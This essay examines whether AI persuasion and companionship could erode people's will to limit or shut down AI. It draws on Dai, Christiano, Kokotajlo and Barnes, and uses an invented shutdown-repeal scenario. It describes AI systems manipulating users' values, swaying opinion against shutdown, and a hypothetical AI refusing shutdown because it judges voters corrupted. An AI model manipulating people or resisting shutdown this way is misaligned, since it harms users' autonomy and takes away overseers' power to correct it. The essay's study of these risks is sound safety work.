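# Whether AI could change human values so that people no longer want to resist it

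## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Some writers on AI safety describe a scenario in which people could still stop an AI system but no longer want to. In this scenario, AI systems that advise people every day and keep them company change what people value until few of them object to AI control. Most accounts of how people could lose control of AI instead describe a system that evades or overpowers its operators, so that people who want to stop it cannot.

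Suppose a country votes by a large majority to let a public authority shut down any AI system. Over the next fifteen years, most citizens come to take advice from AI systems, and many keep an AI companion, a conversational AI that people turn to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Voters start to feel troubled by the thought of shutting down an AI system, which some see as cruel and others as presumptuous. They repeal the power in a second referendum, though nobody has threatened them or rigged the count. If an AI system later does what voters in the first referendum feared, the authority can no longer shut it down, and few citizens regret losing that power.

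The case is invented, though one part of it has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, says that as people grow more attached to AI systems, some may seek to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons. It adds that it is very uncertain how common such motives are.

### Alignment, misalignment and control

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the objectives that people intended for it, and misaligned when it pursues others. Writers differ on whose intentions count, since a developer, a user and society at large may intend different things. Misalignment can arise because developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its objectives into it, and cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of the goal. In one experiment described in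 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Sometimes the system learns the wrong objective from its training. An agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot kept heading for that spot after researchers moved the coin.

Control is distinct from alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, and that safety measures might also keep a misaligned one in check, though researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers severe cases of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it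 is extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes active loss, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control.

The voters fit neither description well. No system disabled the switch, and for years they could have taken back control with another ballot. Instead, they lost the will to resist, meaning the wish, among people able to act on it, to limit, correct or shut down AI systems.

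The argument also does not require a misaligned system. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, uses the term "human safety problems" for the ways human judgment and values may fail when people gain new power, speed or options, even with well-behaved AI. Much alignment research asks whether a system's behaviour matches people's existing preferences, but *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that AI systems also help shape those preferences. A preference shift occurs when a system trained to satisfy people's wants changes those wants. This makes "aligned with human preferences" ambiguous, because a system could meet that standard either by giving people what they already want or by changing their wants to fit what it provides.

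### The five premises

Getting from a persuasive chatbot to the repeal of the shutdown law takes five premises.

1. AI systems gain strong influence over what people want.
2. That influence favours acceptance of AI control.
3. It reaches the people whose opposition matters.
4. It outpaces the defences against it.
5. The change does not reverse in time.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 70 per cent and treated them as independent would give the conclusion a probability of about 17 per cent. That figure ought to be higher because the premises are not independent. Influence strong enough to change what most people want would probably reach officials too, and would be harder to defend against.

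Proponents have some early evidence and a forecast to support the claim of strong influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that much more powerful models that had learned about a person over months or years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". That would be superhuman persuasion, which is persuasion clearly more effective than the best human persuaders could achieve under the same conditions.

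Those who regard persuasion as a small danger doubt that AI will become persuasive enough to change people's values. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give reasons for this doubt but leave the question open. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined their methods of persuasion, and language models may not improve on the most persuasive messages that people can produce. Another objection is that AI could mislead people but would not change what they value. On this view, the danger is that people would be falsely reassured and acquiesce because they were wrong about what AI was doing.

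Strong influence could also push people's values in any direction, so the argument must explain why it would push them towards accepting AI control. A misaligned system might pursue that outcome, or it might just have unusual values and a very large audience. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* points out that an AI not clever enough to seize power could still promote its values by ordinary means, such as writing, making videos or talking to the billions of people who use it. One opposing view is that rival messages cancel out, a possibility that Jones and Bergen raise for content that language models produce on both sides of a dispute. Another is that influence will serve whoever owns the system. Amodei has a worry of this kind, that an unscrupulous leader could use AI to secure people's loyalty, which is different from getting them to accept rule by AI.

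Only a few people's opposition may matter, because a handful of officials or engineers can decide whether to switch a system off. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another essay, singles out government as the place where AI persuasion would be most worrying. It deals with AI systems that try to convince officials of specific falsehoods, so it gives more support to the claim that AI could influence the people who matter than to the claim that it could change their values. But a few unpersuaded people in the right posts might also be enough to keep a shutdown possible. Those who think persuasion is a secondary danger add that an AI system able to take control by force or economic power would not need anyone's consent.

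Advocates of cognitive security, or measures to protect people's judgment from manipulation, dispute that these defences must fail. The simplest measure is a warning, but early results are discouraging. In an earlier study cited in the paper on the chatbot experiment on moral values, biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues even after the researchers had told them about the bias.

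The final view is that opposition recovers. People might turn against AI after a scandal or an accident, tire of their AI companions, or raise children who find the attachment embarrassing. No experiment has tested this yet. Fourteen days is a long time for the effect of one conversation to last, but we can infer very little from it about a generation's politics.

### The point of no return

A reversal "in time" implies a deadline. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argued that the date that matters for anyone hoping to prevent a takeover is the point of no return, after which people can no longer significantly reduce the risk from AI. That point can pass before anything has visibly gone wrong. Kokotajlo wrote that people who plan around a takeover tend to picture instead the day when AI systems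 hold firm political control and monopolise violence.

He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers will soon release their own. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the last, AI is not yet very capable at anything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have destroyed "collective epistemology", a society's shared ways of working out what is true, and no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

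In all three examples, the chance to win people over is lost because the developers cannot be convinced soon enough, the money has created too many opponents, or public argument has become too tribal to settle anything. The point of no return could therefore come when opposition is lost, years before any catastrophe. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, society is divided, and the human factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools. The value-change argument applies the same reasoning to a society that is united and content.

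The point of no return probably came before the repeal, when opinion had moved so far that no campaign could have saved the law. People living through that year would have noticed little beyond a change in the polls, and to voters the repeal looks like the moment of loss. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence over the future gradually, over several years. The date also depends on whose influence is at stake, since a minister who can delay a bill still has some influence after an ordinary citizen has lost hers. Lost opposition marks the point only if opposition would have made a difference and does not return. If developers would have ignored the shutdown law anyway, the point had passed before any voter changed her mind.

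### Beliefs, attitudes, values and actions

A vote for repeal is an action, and different changes in the voter could explain it. She may have acquired a belief, which is something she takes to be true, such as that the AI systems now running are safe. She may have formed an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as warmth towards the system that helped her through a parent's illness. Or her values may have changed, which are the standards of what matters that she applies to many different choices. For example, she may no longer think it important that people govern themselves.

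Two people can both vote for repeal, but their reasons affect whether the decision could later be reversed. A voter who backed repeal because she believed the AI systems were safe has a reason to reconsider when one of them fails badly, but a voter who no longer cares whether people govern themselves might hear about the failure and be unmoved.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, similarly separates distorted value judgments from distorted actions when classifying conversations. A value judgment is distorted when the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that do not reflect the user's authentic values, for instance through confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without critical thought. Distorted action covers cases where the AI leads someone to do things that do not express those values. A person can follow a chatbot's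 directions and later regret it without their values having changed.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their reasoning. Jones and Bergen contrast it with rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, so that the persuaded person understands how and why their mind changed. They doubt that there is a sharp line between the two, because a speaker can mislead just by choosing which facts to present.

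Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential account equates manipulation with hidden influence, which covers deception well but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because their targets notice them. An AI companion whose replies turned cold whenever its user spoke up for regulation would be applying pressure openly.

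The same entry distinguishes these everyday tactics from "global manipulation", the radical reprogramming of most of a person's mental states. Philosophers usually imagine this as brain engineering or brainwashing. Amodei's forecast falls somewhere between the two, because AI would use conversation and long acquaintance to achieve something close to reprogramming.

### When a change of values is corruption

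A change in a person's values is value corruption if they would have rejected the change beforehand and would not, on reflection, endorse the process that caused it. Many people hold convictions at fifty that would have appalled them at twenty, but this is not corruption if they endorse the reading and experience that changed their minds. Someone who acquires a taste for a soft drink from an advertisement may resent the method, but this is not corruption either if she would not have objected to the taste beforehand.

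The voters who created the shutdown power would almost certainly have rejected the prospect of one day thinking it wrong to use. Whether AI corrupted their values then depends on how their views changed over the next fifteen years. If they argued in public about whether AI systems can suffer, heard good evidence on both sides and were free to stop listening at any time, most of them would endorse that process. The repeal would then be an ordinary change of mind, even if it dismayed the people who had campaigned for the law. But if their AI companions had nudged them a little each day towards a conclusion that suited a developer, most would object once they found out.

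Philosophers disagree about how to tell corruption from moral learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives one reason, which is that manipulation may distort a person's judgment of her own desires as much as the desires themselves. Some philosophers look instead at how a person came to hold a value, but they must then say which ways of coming to hold a value are sound.

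## The view that human values become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai approached the problem of unsound value changes through machine learning. In 2018 he argued that people's values are reliable only in conditions close to those that shaped them, and that AI could take people far outside those conditions before their values had time to adjust. He worried that even an AI system trying to help could corrupt its users' values by accident. He also complained that some safety researchers looked for faults in AI systems while assuming that the people in charge of them had none.

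### Two weaknesses of machine learning

A machine-learning model learns from examples and usually does well on new examples of the same kind. Its performance can drop sharply when the kind of example changes, which researchers call distributional shift. The agent that kept heading for the coin's old position failed in this way, although nobody had tried to fool it.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail, often through a change too slight for a person to notice. Suppose an image classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score moves by about 0.1. If every pixel instead changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score moves by 10. Both altered pictures look like the original. A deliberate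 search easily finds the harmful pattern, which random noise almost never produces.

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that researchers had written hundreds and thousands of papers on defences against this weakness. Still, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain vulnerable to this kind of attack.

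### The same weaknesses in people

Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either problem. He had previously thought that people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to the gloomier view that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations and badly almost everywhere around it.

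He illustrated this with a computer game. A player discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May the player shut it down? Does it matter whether the player saves the game first, or saves it but never intends to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Most people have no settled answers because they have never needed any. Dai pointed out that leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because if shutting it down would be fine, keeping it running could waste resources that might have created more value elsewhere.

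The voters who repealed the shutdown law had learned kindness from dealing with people and animals, and they extended it to AI systems. They may have been right to do so, or may have applied a good instinct to a case it does not fit, and on Dai's view their feelings are poor evidence of which is true.

Dai also guessed that people value a simplified mental picture of the physical world rather than the world itself, and that their values fail when a situation is too alien for them to form the picture. The part of the mind that builds the picture could also have exploitable faults. He thought that many ineffective charities might work by exploiting people's sense of how much good they are doing. But a donor fooled in this way has a false belief about the charity, and her values have not changed.

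Some biological evidence supports the comparison, but it comes only from vision. Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex were about as easy to mislead with deliberately chosen images as the units of an artificial network trained to resist such images. Recognising what is in a picture is very different from holding a moral view that someone has kept and debated for years.

### Four ways a helpful AI could corrupt values

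In Dai's first route, AI gives people so much power, or puts them in such unfamiliar circumstances, that their moral development cannot keep up. A ruler who could suddenly redesign human nature, for example, would have no tradition to draw on. This depends on how fast the change is, because people keep learning throughout their lives, unlike a model whose training has ended, and each generation grows up in the world as it then is. Critics make the same point against a related analogy, in which evolution trained humans for one environment and modern life then deployed them in another. The objection is weaker if AI brings several generations' worth of change within a few years. Even then, the damage would mostly be to the quality of the future, since people with badly confused values might still be willing to switch an AI system off.

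AI could also invent options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as far more powerful versions of addictive games and social media. Dai conceded that new addictions would appear without AI, but he expected AI to speed up their invention more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them. One commenter thought this danger might not be neglected, because almost everyone can imagine a population that spends its life in addictive virtual reality. Such addictions may or may not weaken the will to resist AI. People who depend on an AI system for their greatest pleasure have a reason to keep it running, but many addicts still wish someone would take away the thing they are addicted to.

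The next route starts with an AI system that tries to find out what people most want by searching many possibilities for the one they would rate highest. Every rating contains some error, so the search favours possibilities that people overrate. If the true worth of the options and the errors in the ratings both follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical option is error. If the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a wide enough search can select almost entirely for error. Dai compared this to searching for adversarial examples against the user's own values. The system can do this without changing what people want, by finding cases where their wants already go wrong. This route threatens the will to resist mainly when the search covers AI itself, for example when a developer tests thousands of personalities for an assistant and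 keeps the one that users find hardest to refuse.

Finally, an AI system might produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even when it is acting in good faith at a user's request. Engineers usually discover a bad design when the structure fails, but philosophers have no comparable test for a bad argument. Another researcher hoped that AI could recognise philosophy written to persuade. Dai asked how anyone would train it to distinguish such philosophy from correct philosophy that happens to be very persuasive. Of the four routes, this one leads most directly to people losing the will to resist. If enough people had accepted an argument that humans have no right to restrict other minds, that argument alone could have led to the repeal.

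### Deliberate corruption and its advantages

The four routes assume good intentions. Dai also worried about a world with many AI systems, some misaligned and others aligned with particular owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to change other people's values for the owner's benefit, even if everyone else lost more than the owner gained.

He thought attackers would have an easier job than defenders. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the desired values or started to act in ways that benefit the attacker, which gives an AI system something definite to learn from. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Proposals to filter out manipulation run into the same problem. A person could cut off all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what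 an AI system had told them, but would then lose most of what helps people to grow morally.

The comparison with machine learning favours the attacker less than Dai suggests. Carlini said in the same talk that there is basically one way to make adversarial examples, gradient descent, which calculates how small changes to an input would alter the model's output and uses the results to adjust the input step by step. Nobody can do that calculation for a person, or restart the same person from the same state a thousand times to see which message works. An AI system that talks to millions of people could learn a good deal by trial and error, but those lessons would be about people in general and might fail on any particular person.

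Defences against manipulation are also harder to test in people than in models. Carlini explained that gradient descent makes it fairly simple to test a proposed defence for a model, since the tester can run the attack against it. There is no equivalent test for a school course on manipulation, or for a person who feels sure that she would notice. She could find out that her defences were inadequate only by being manipulated, and she might not notice even then.

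The second advantage Dai described goes to people, or AI systems, with simple values. Someone who cares only about the glory of a god, or about making the universe as technologically advanced as possible, does not expect to learn anything more about morality, so he can tell an AI system to block every message that might change his mind. Someone who is unsure what matters cannot do this without giving up the chance to find out. The most dogmatic participants would therefore start with an advantage in a contest to spread and protect their own values. This also counts against strategy-stealing, the assumption that any group could keep its share of influence by copying what its rivals do, because the uncertain group cannot block messages in the same way.

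Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did not see why value corruption deserved special attention here. He argued that rival AI systems could do terrible things even if each was aligned with its owner, just as rival states can fight a nuclear war. He preferred to avoid such rivalry altogether, though he admitted that this looked very hard. Dai answered that AI systems might escape the general problem by learning to cooperate, perhaps even by merging in a way that each could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how strong each side was beforehand, and by then the contest over values would have weakened people whose values were complex and uncertain.

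Most of this concerns whose values shape the future. For example, an owner who uses AI to spread a religion changes what people value without making them more willing to accept rule by AI. The attacker's advantage threatens the will to resist when the attacker is a misaligned system, or a company that wants no restrictions on its products, and its goal is for people to stop objecting.

Dai has since applied the worry to proposals for spreading control of AI. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists risks he has tried to explain over the years. In a discussion under it in November 2025, he wrote that spreading AI power more widely would make almost every problem on the list worse. He doubted that the average person, or humanity collectively, would be more concerned about the foundations of ethics than the typical head of an AI company is.

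### Whether reasoning would catch the error

Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He was then a PhD student at Berkeley and, according to the EA Forum, founded the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research, in 2018. He agreed that people's quick moral reactions would be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments. But people can also reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding, and he was not convinced that this ability would fail in the same way.

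The success of explicit reasoning in places very unlike those where humans evolved is good evidence for his view. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to those in their training data. If human reasoning were that fragile, it is hard to see how it could have produced modern science.

Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct moral judgments, given enough time and friendly people to discuss them with. But he expected it to go wrong often before then, and thought that only a small fraction of people might ever get there. A commenter called cousin_it defended instinct, arguing that a grand theory may imply that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, and that a gut feeling that this is wrong is then what saves them. Dai came to agree that instinct and reasoning should check each other.

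He did not expect the check to hold against a powerful AI system. Instinct and reasoning can err in the same direction, as they do when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults were cases in which human persuaders had already overcome both. In support, Shah noted that adversarial examples made for one machine learning model often fool models with a different design, so combining several models gives little protection. He also agreed, on balance, that there are probably arguments that would fool human reasoning the way adversarial examples fool a classifier.

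By the end, the two differed mainly over degree. Dai's historical examples show that manipulators have taken over the judgment of large numbers of people, but also that many people in the same societies resisted and that the movements did not win everyone over permanently. The cults count against the view that AI could never remove people's desire to resist it, but anyone who thinks this is likely has to explain why AI systems would succeed with the people whom cults never reach.

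### Whether the analogy adds anything

Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, asked what the comparison with security flaws in machine learning contributed, since everyone accepts that people behave badly in response to some inputs. He thought the problem and the available remedies were quite different in the human case. But he accepted much of the substance, and wrote that deliberating correctly was "much harder than manipulating values".

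Dai replied that the analogy should change how much people trust human judgment. A programmer who believes her software has a few rare bugs would ship it and fix them later, but she would not ship it if she learned that it works only on the few inputs she tested. The difference matters, but human judgment is like the second program only if it fails nearly everywhere outside familiar conditions, and Shah's point about science is evidence that it does not.

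In a related exchange, Christiano sketched one possible argument for worrying about value corruption. For it to hold, human values would have to be very sensitive to people's surroundings, and AI would have to speed up the changes that disturb values more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent the damage. People would also have to be able to improve that understanding before advanced AI arrives, and then use it. Because the argument depended on all these conditions, he wanted to explore several such arguments and find out which uncertainties mattered most.

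Christiano thought the problem important but, as a rough judgment, rated it well below intent alignment. He thought two doubts probably explained most of his disagreement with Dai. First, he thought that if AI systems are aligned, people who care about the problem can protect themselves by keeping their moral reflection apart from the competitive world. At the extreme, they could deliberate in isolation for as long as necessary and take control of their resources only when ready. Second, he thought a lack of understanding is rarely the obstacle, because most people don't care how their preferences change. Dai asked how Christiano could believe this and still expect the losses to be small. The second doubt also makes people's loss of the will to resist more of a concern, since those who don't care how their preferences change are unlikely to object while AI is changing them.

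In 2018 Dai was puzzled that researchers mostly did not respond to the analogy. Shah suggested that people who agree with a post tend not to comment on it. By 2025 Dai had drawn a general argument from the difficulty of getting such problems noticed. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* he argued that making obscure problems understandable matters more than solving either obscure or well-understood ones, because solving well-understood problems brings advanced AI sooner and solutions to obscure ones are unlikely to be used in real systems. He added that some of the problems he had raised had become better understood over the years. His list of problems from that November still has a separate heading for human-AI safety, which covers catastrophic risks from "the interaction between human nature and AI design".

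### Whether values can be wrong about themselves

Another commenter raised a more basic difficulty. A classifier makes a mistake when it disagrees with the people who look at the picture, but a person's values have no comparable standard to be checked against. If a person prefers one strange future to another, that future is better by her own values. The commenter also doubted that people give random answers in alien situations, since someone with no view about two outcomes might be indifferent between them.

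Research on classifiers gives this objection some support. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a model only on adversarial examples, and it performed well on ordinary test images. The strange patterns in those examples therefore carried real information about the pictures. On this interpretation, the original classifiers worked properly and had picked up on features that people ignore. Calling their responses to adversarial examples errors presupposes a human standard, which the commenter could not find for values.

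Dai admitted that he had no formal account of the mistake. His intuition was that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by cosmic rays hitting the brain. A judgment that results from stretching someone's values far beyond their normal range seemed to him closer to the cosmic-ray case. He also objected when Christiano described the issue as one of people's preferences about how society's values evolve. Mathematicians would not say that they merely have preferences about how their beliefs evolve, because they want those beliefs to be true. Dai thought that ethics might be the same, and that it was rash to assume otherwise until the question was settled.

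The idea of value corruption does not require moral truth, because its tests use the person's own standards. However, an AI system capable of changing her values might also change what she would endorse on reflection. A further comment under Dai's post argued that either people can never recognise the situations in which their values fail, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their full set of values was never at fault. But people often recognise such situations too late, as many gamblers do. Understanding what had happened to them would not help the voters if it came only after the authority had lost the power to act.

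The first commenter also thought that an aligned and very intelligent system would see the danger and avoid it. Dai was less sure, because the system might need to ask its user about something neither of them understood, and might not know how to ask without distorting the answer. A very cautious system might do almost nothing, while a less cautious one might corrupt the user despite trying hard not to. Other users might not care about the danger, and their systems might not either.

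### Whether unreliable people should stay in control

If people's values are unreliable, their wish to stop an AI system may be unreliable too. Dai accepted this. He suggested that AI might offer a chance both to move power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to AI systems designed to be safe from the start, and to help people reflect better. He also saw a conflict between safety and corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it. Christiano replied that a system could be corrigible by an idealised version of its operators. Dai thought some of the conflict would remain, because even idealised people might not be perfectly safe.

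Dai's own proposal was to base an AI system's ultimate goal on what idealised humans would conclude after long reflection. These humans would be computer emulations of people's brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. Running the emulations would be impractical, so the system would begin by learning from real people instead. If those people later became corrupted, the system might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out the idealised humans' conclusions itself.

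Shah said he would often trust real people in a situation over idealised ones reasoning about it from a safe distance. Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose to go through any experience they thought would improve their judgment, and Shah accepted that he had misunderstood the purpose of the idealisation. He still hoped developers could train the people who supervise AI systems to overcome these problems. Christiano pointed out that this would not deal with everyone else, because trained supervisors cannot replace the users whose wishes the finished systems serve.

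An AI system built on Dai's plan might have kept obeying the shutdown authority after the repeal, on the grounds that the voters would not have given up the power if they had reflected undisturbed. It might also refuse to shut down when a majority of real voters demanded it, because it concluded that someone had corrupted them.

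## The view that AI persuasion would be used to win people over

Some writers expect an AI system, or people using one, to change the public's values deliberately. A misaligned AI system would benefit if people stopped trying to correct it. A government, company or movement that controlled an AI system could use it to gain supporters, and might also want the public not to object to the AI. These writers disagree about whether misaligned AI or human misuse is the greater danger, and about how persuasive the AI would have to be.

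### Why copying a rival may not be enough

The strategy-stealing assumption is a reason to think that people could compete with unaligned AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) stated roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible when it serves many different goals, as money and computing power do, so people can decide later how to use it.

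Suppose people with aligned AI systems control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. Those people could form 99 groups, each with about the same resources as the unaligned AI. If that AI finds a good way to gain influence, such as buying computer chips, each group can have its own AI do the same. With equal resources and equally good strategies, none of the hundred players should expect to do better than the rest, so people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Christiano took this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. People might do even better by acting together to shut the unaligned AI down, though they would have to want to do so.

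Dai thought the name was misleading, because researchers were trying to make the assumption true rather than taking it for granted. Christiano said he would welcome a better name for that research goal. A blog post, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, restates the idea in terms of power. Humanity starts with all the power, so AI systems can end up with all of it only if people give some up and cannot get it back. As long as people do not want to give up power, they can lose it only by making a mistake. The value-change argument is about the case where people do want to give it up.

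Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail, including two that involve persuasion. In one, an aligned AI system has the goal "whatever Paul wants". A rival who cannot tamper with the system can still subvert it by changing what Paul wants. The system still serves Paul, using all his money and computers, but it now pursues something the rival chose. People cannot do the same to an unaligned AI with a fixed goal, because it has no owner to persuade. If the unaligned AI in the example won over ten of the 99 groups, it would have 11 per cent of the world's resources without a fight.

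How vulnerable Paul is to manipulation depends on what "wants" means. In the comments under his post, Christiano explained that by a person's preferences he usually means what the person would want after idealised reflection. This definition might protect Paul's original aims from a manipulator. But a commenter called riceissa pointed out that the real Paul might then be unhappy with what his AI did, as with Dai's plan to rely on idealised humans. Christiano replied that he cared about a person's actual preferences, and that no particular process of reflection was certain to capture them.

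The assumption could also fail because some values are easier to persuade people of than others. A group whose values are harder to argue for could copy its rival's methods exactly and still lose members to it. Yet even an AI system with a goal few people would share, such as filling the world with paperclips, would only need to persuade people that restraining AI is wrong. The voters who repealed the shutdown law came to believe this for reasons that many decent people would find appealing.

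Dai also argued that, even if nobody's values change, an AI system that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects for them, especially when unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes. Some strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand, let alone copy. Christiano shared some of this concern. He was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time", and said that this probably belonged on his list.

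### Persuasion tools in human hands

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, was mainly concerned with human groups that use AI, rather than with an AI that has aims of its own. *Persuasion Tools*, which he labelled as speculation, describes six kinds of tool:

- Analysers extend the audience research and testing that advertisers and political campaigns already do.
- Feeders choose what people see, as news feeds and search engines do.
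- Chatbots talk to people directly. Their owners could retrain a popular one to promote a government or an ideology.
- Coaches advise a human persuader about a particular person.
- Drugs could make people more suggestible.
- An "Imperius Curse" is an adversarial example that makes its target agree to a request or even switch sides. Kokotajlo presumed that it would work on AI systems, which an attacker can copy and experiment on, but not on people.

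He thought such tools might become powerful before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because persuasion does not require AGI and most of the tools already existed in a weak form. Language models were improving especially fast, and they had made it easy to measure things like a user's ideology, which gives developers something to train a system on. He also thought the tools could improve a lot. A human persuader meets too few people to learn which complicated approaches work on whom, but a system with records of millions of conversations could. It would also learn faster than earlier propagandists, who had only slow and unreliable signs of whether they were succeeding.

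Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion tools to lead to fewer and stronger ideologies. Movements would use the tools to keep their own members loyal and to recruit outsiders. The balance between movements might stay the same if their tools were equally good, but larger movements have more money and data to build them, and the tools improve with use. Whoever controlled a movement's tools could also impose a standard version of its beliefs, which would reduce splits.

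Small improvements in persuasion could matter a good deal. One of his examples was a tool that made a movement's ideas spread at a 10 per cent higher rate. If that advantage lasted through ten rounds of people passing the ideas on, the ideas would reach about 2.6 times as many people. In practice the gain would be smaller, because rivals would respond and the movement would run out of people who were easy to recruit.

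This does not explain why the winning ideologies would favour control by AI. A movement to ban AI could use the same tools, and its members would be just as hard to win back. The winning ideologies might favour AI because the groups with the best tools would probably be those that build AI or can afford the most of it, and they would have an interest in keeping it running. But a government in that position might want strict limits on everyone else's AI, and would want to be able to switch off its own.

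Kokotajlo also thought it unlikely that better arguments on every side would help the truth to win, because this did not seem to have happened during two decades of widespread internet use. Still, he did not think AI persuasion was likely to drive the world insane. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving society's shared reasoning worse but not ruined. He put the probability that the problem was more important than AI alignment at 5 per cent. Even a modest decline in shared reasoning worried him, because it might come just when society needed to recognise and deal with the risks from AI.

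### Trust in a single source

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes tried to define powerful persuasion precisely enough to forecast it. She described one kind of highly competent persuasion and two kinds of moderately competent persuasion. She based the essay largely on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also works on risks from AI.

| Kind of persuasion | What would count | Probability |
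|---|---|---|
| Highly competent | People talk to an AI avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and show them fake evidence. About half then trust it more than other sources, and still do for the next few days. | 15% |
| Moderately competent (companion) | After some months with an AI persona made for them, about half of people have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and someone else fully controls the opinions it conveys. | 30% |
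| Moderately competent (assistant) | About half of people go to their AI assistant for advice and expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they cannot check. They let it strongly filter the information they receive. | 30% |

Barnes called these probabilities "very made-up". They estimate how likely each kind is to become technically possible with about $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning, and at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. She thought persuasion would matter less in its own right after that, because a system capable of such planning could use it as one of many ways to gain power.

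Trust is central to all three definitions. Barnes pointed out that a persuader can succeed without permanently changing someone's mind in one conversation, as long as the person comes to trust one source above the others and returns to it before the effect wears off. Someone who reads the news only in her assistant's summaries may never see criticism of the assistant, and if a friend mentions some, she may ask the assistant whether it is true. The assistant could have earned her trust by being right whenever she was able to check.

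There were good reasons not to put the probabilities higher. Evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate us, because people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly. Political canvassing seems to have very small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes also thought that social media had probably not increased polarisation, whereas Kokotajlo believed that public reasoning had got worse in the internet's most recent decade.

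However, she thought that existing persuasion was limited by how little personal attention each person gets. A canvasser has a few minutes on the doorstep, while a friend or partner has years. AI could give everyone that kind of attention, so it could have a large effect on opinion even if it were no more persuasive per hour than a person. This makes AI companions and assistants more worrying than a single brilliant speech, though developers would find it harder to train a system for lasting influence. They can easily ask people what they think straight after a conversation, but those opinions may not last or affect what people do.

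Barnes rated the danger well below that of ordinary misalignment, but her pessimistic scenario for 2031 closely resembles the repeal of the shutdown law. In it, companies facing unwelcome regulation use companion bots to sway public opinion, and users feel sorry for a companion that is "afraid of getting modified or shut down". The companies' motive is commercial, and the scenario doesn't require any AI system to have aims of its own. Barnes also thought there was probably a point of no return, after which whoever controlled the persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify which AI systems were truthful.

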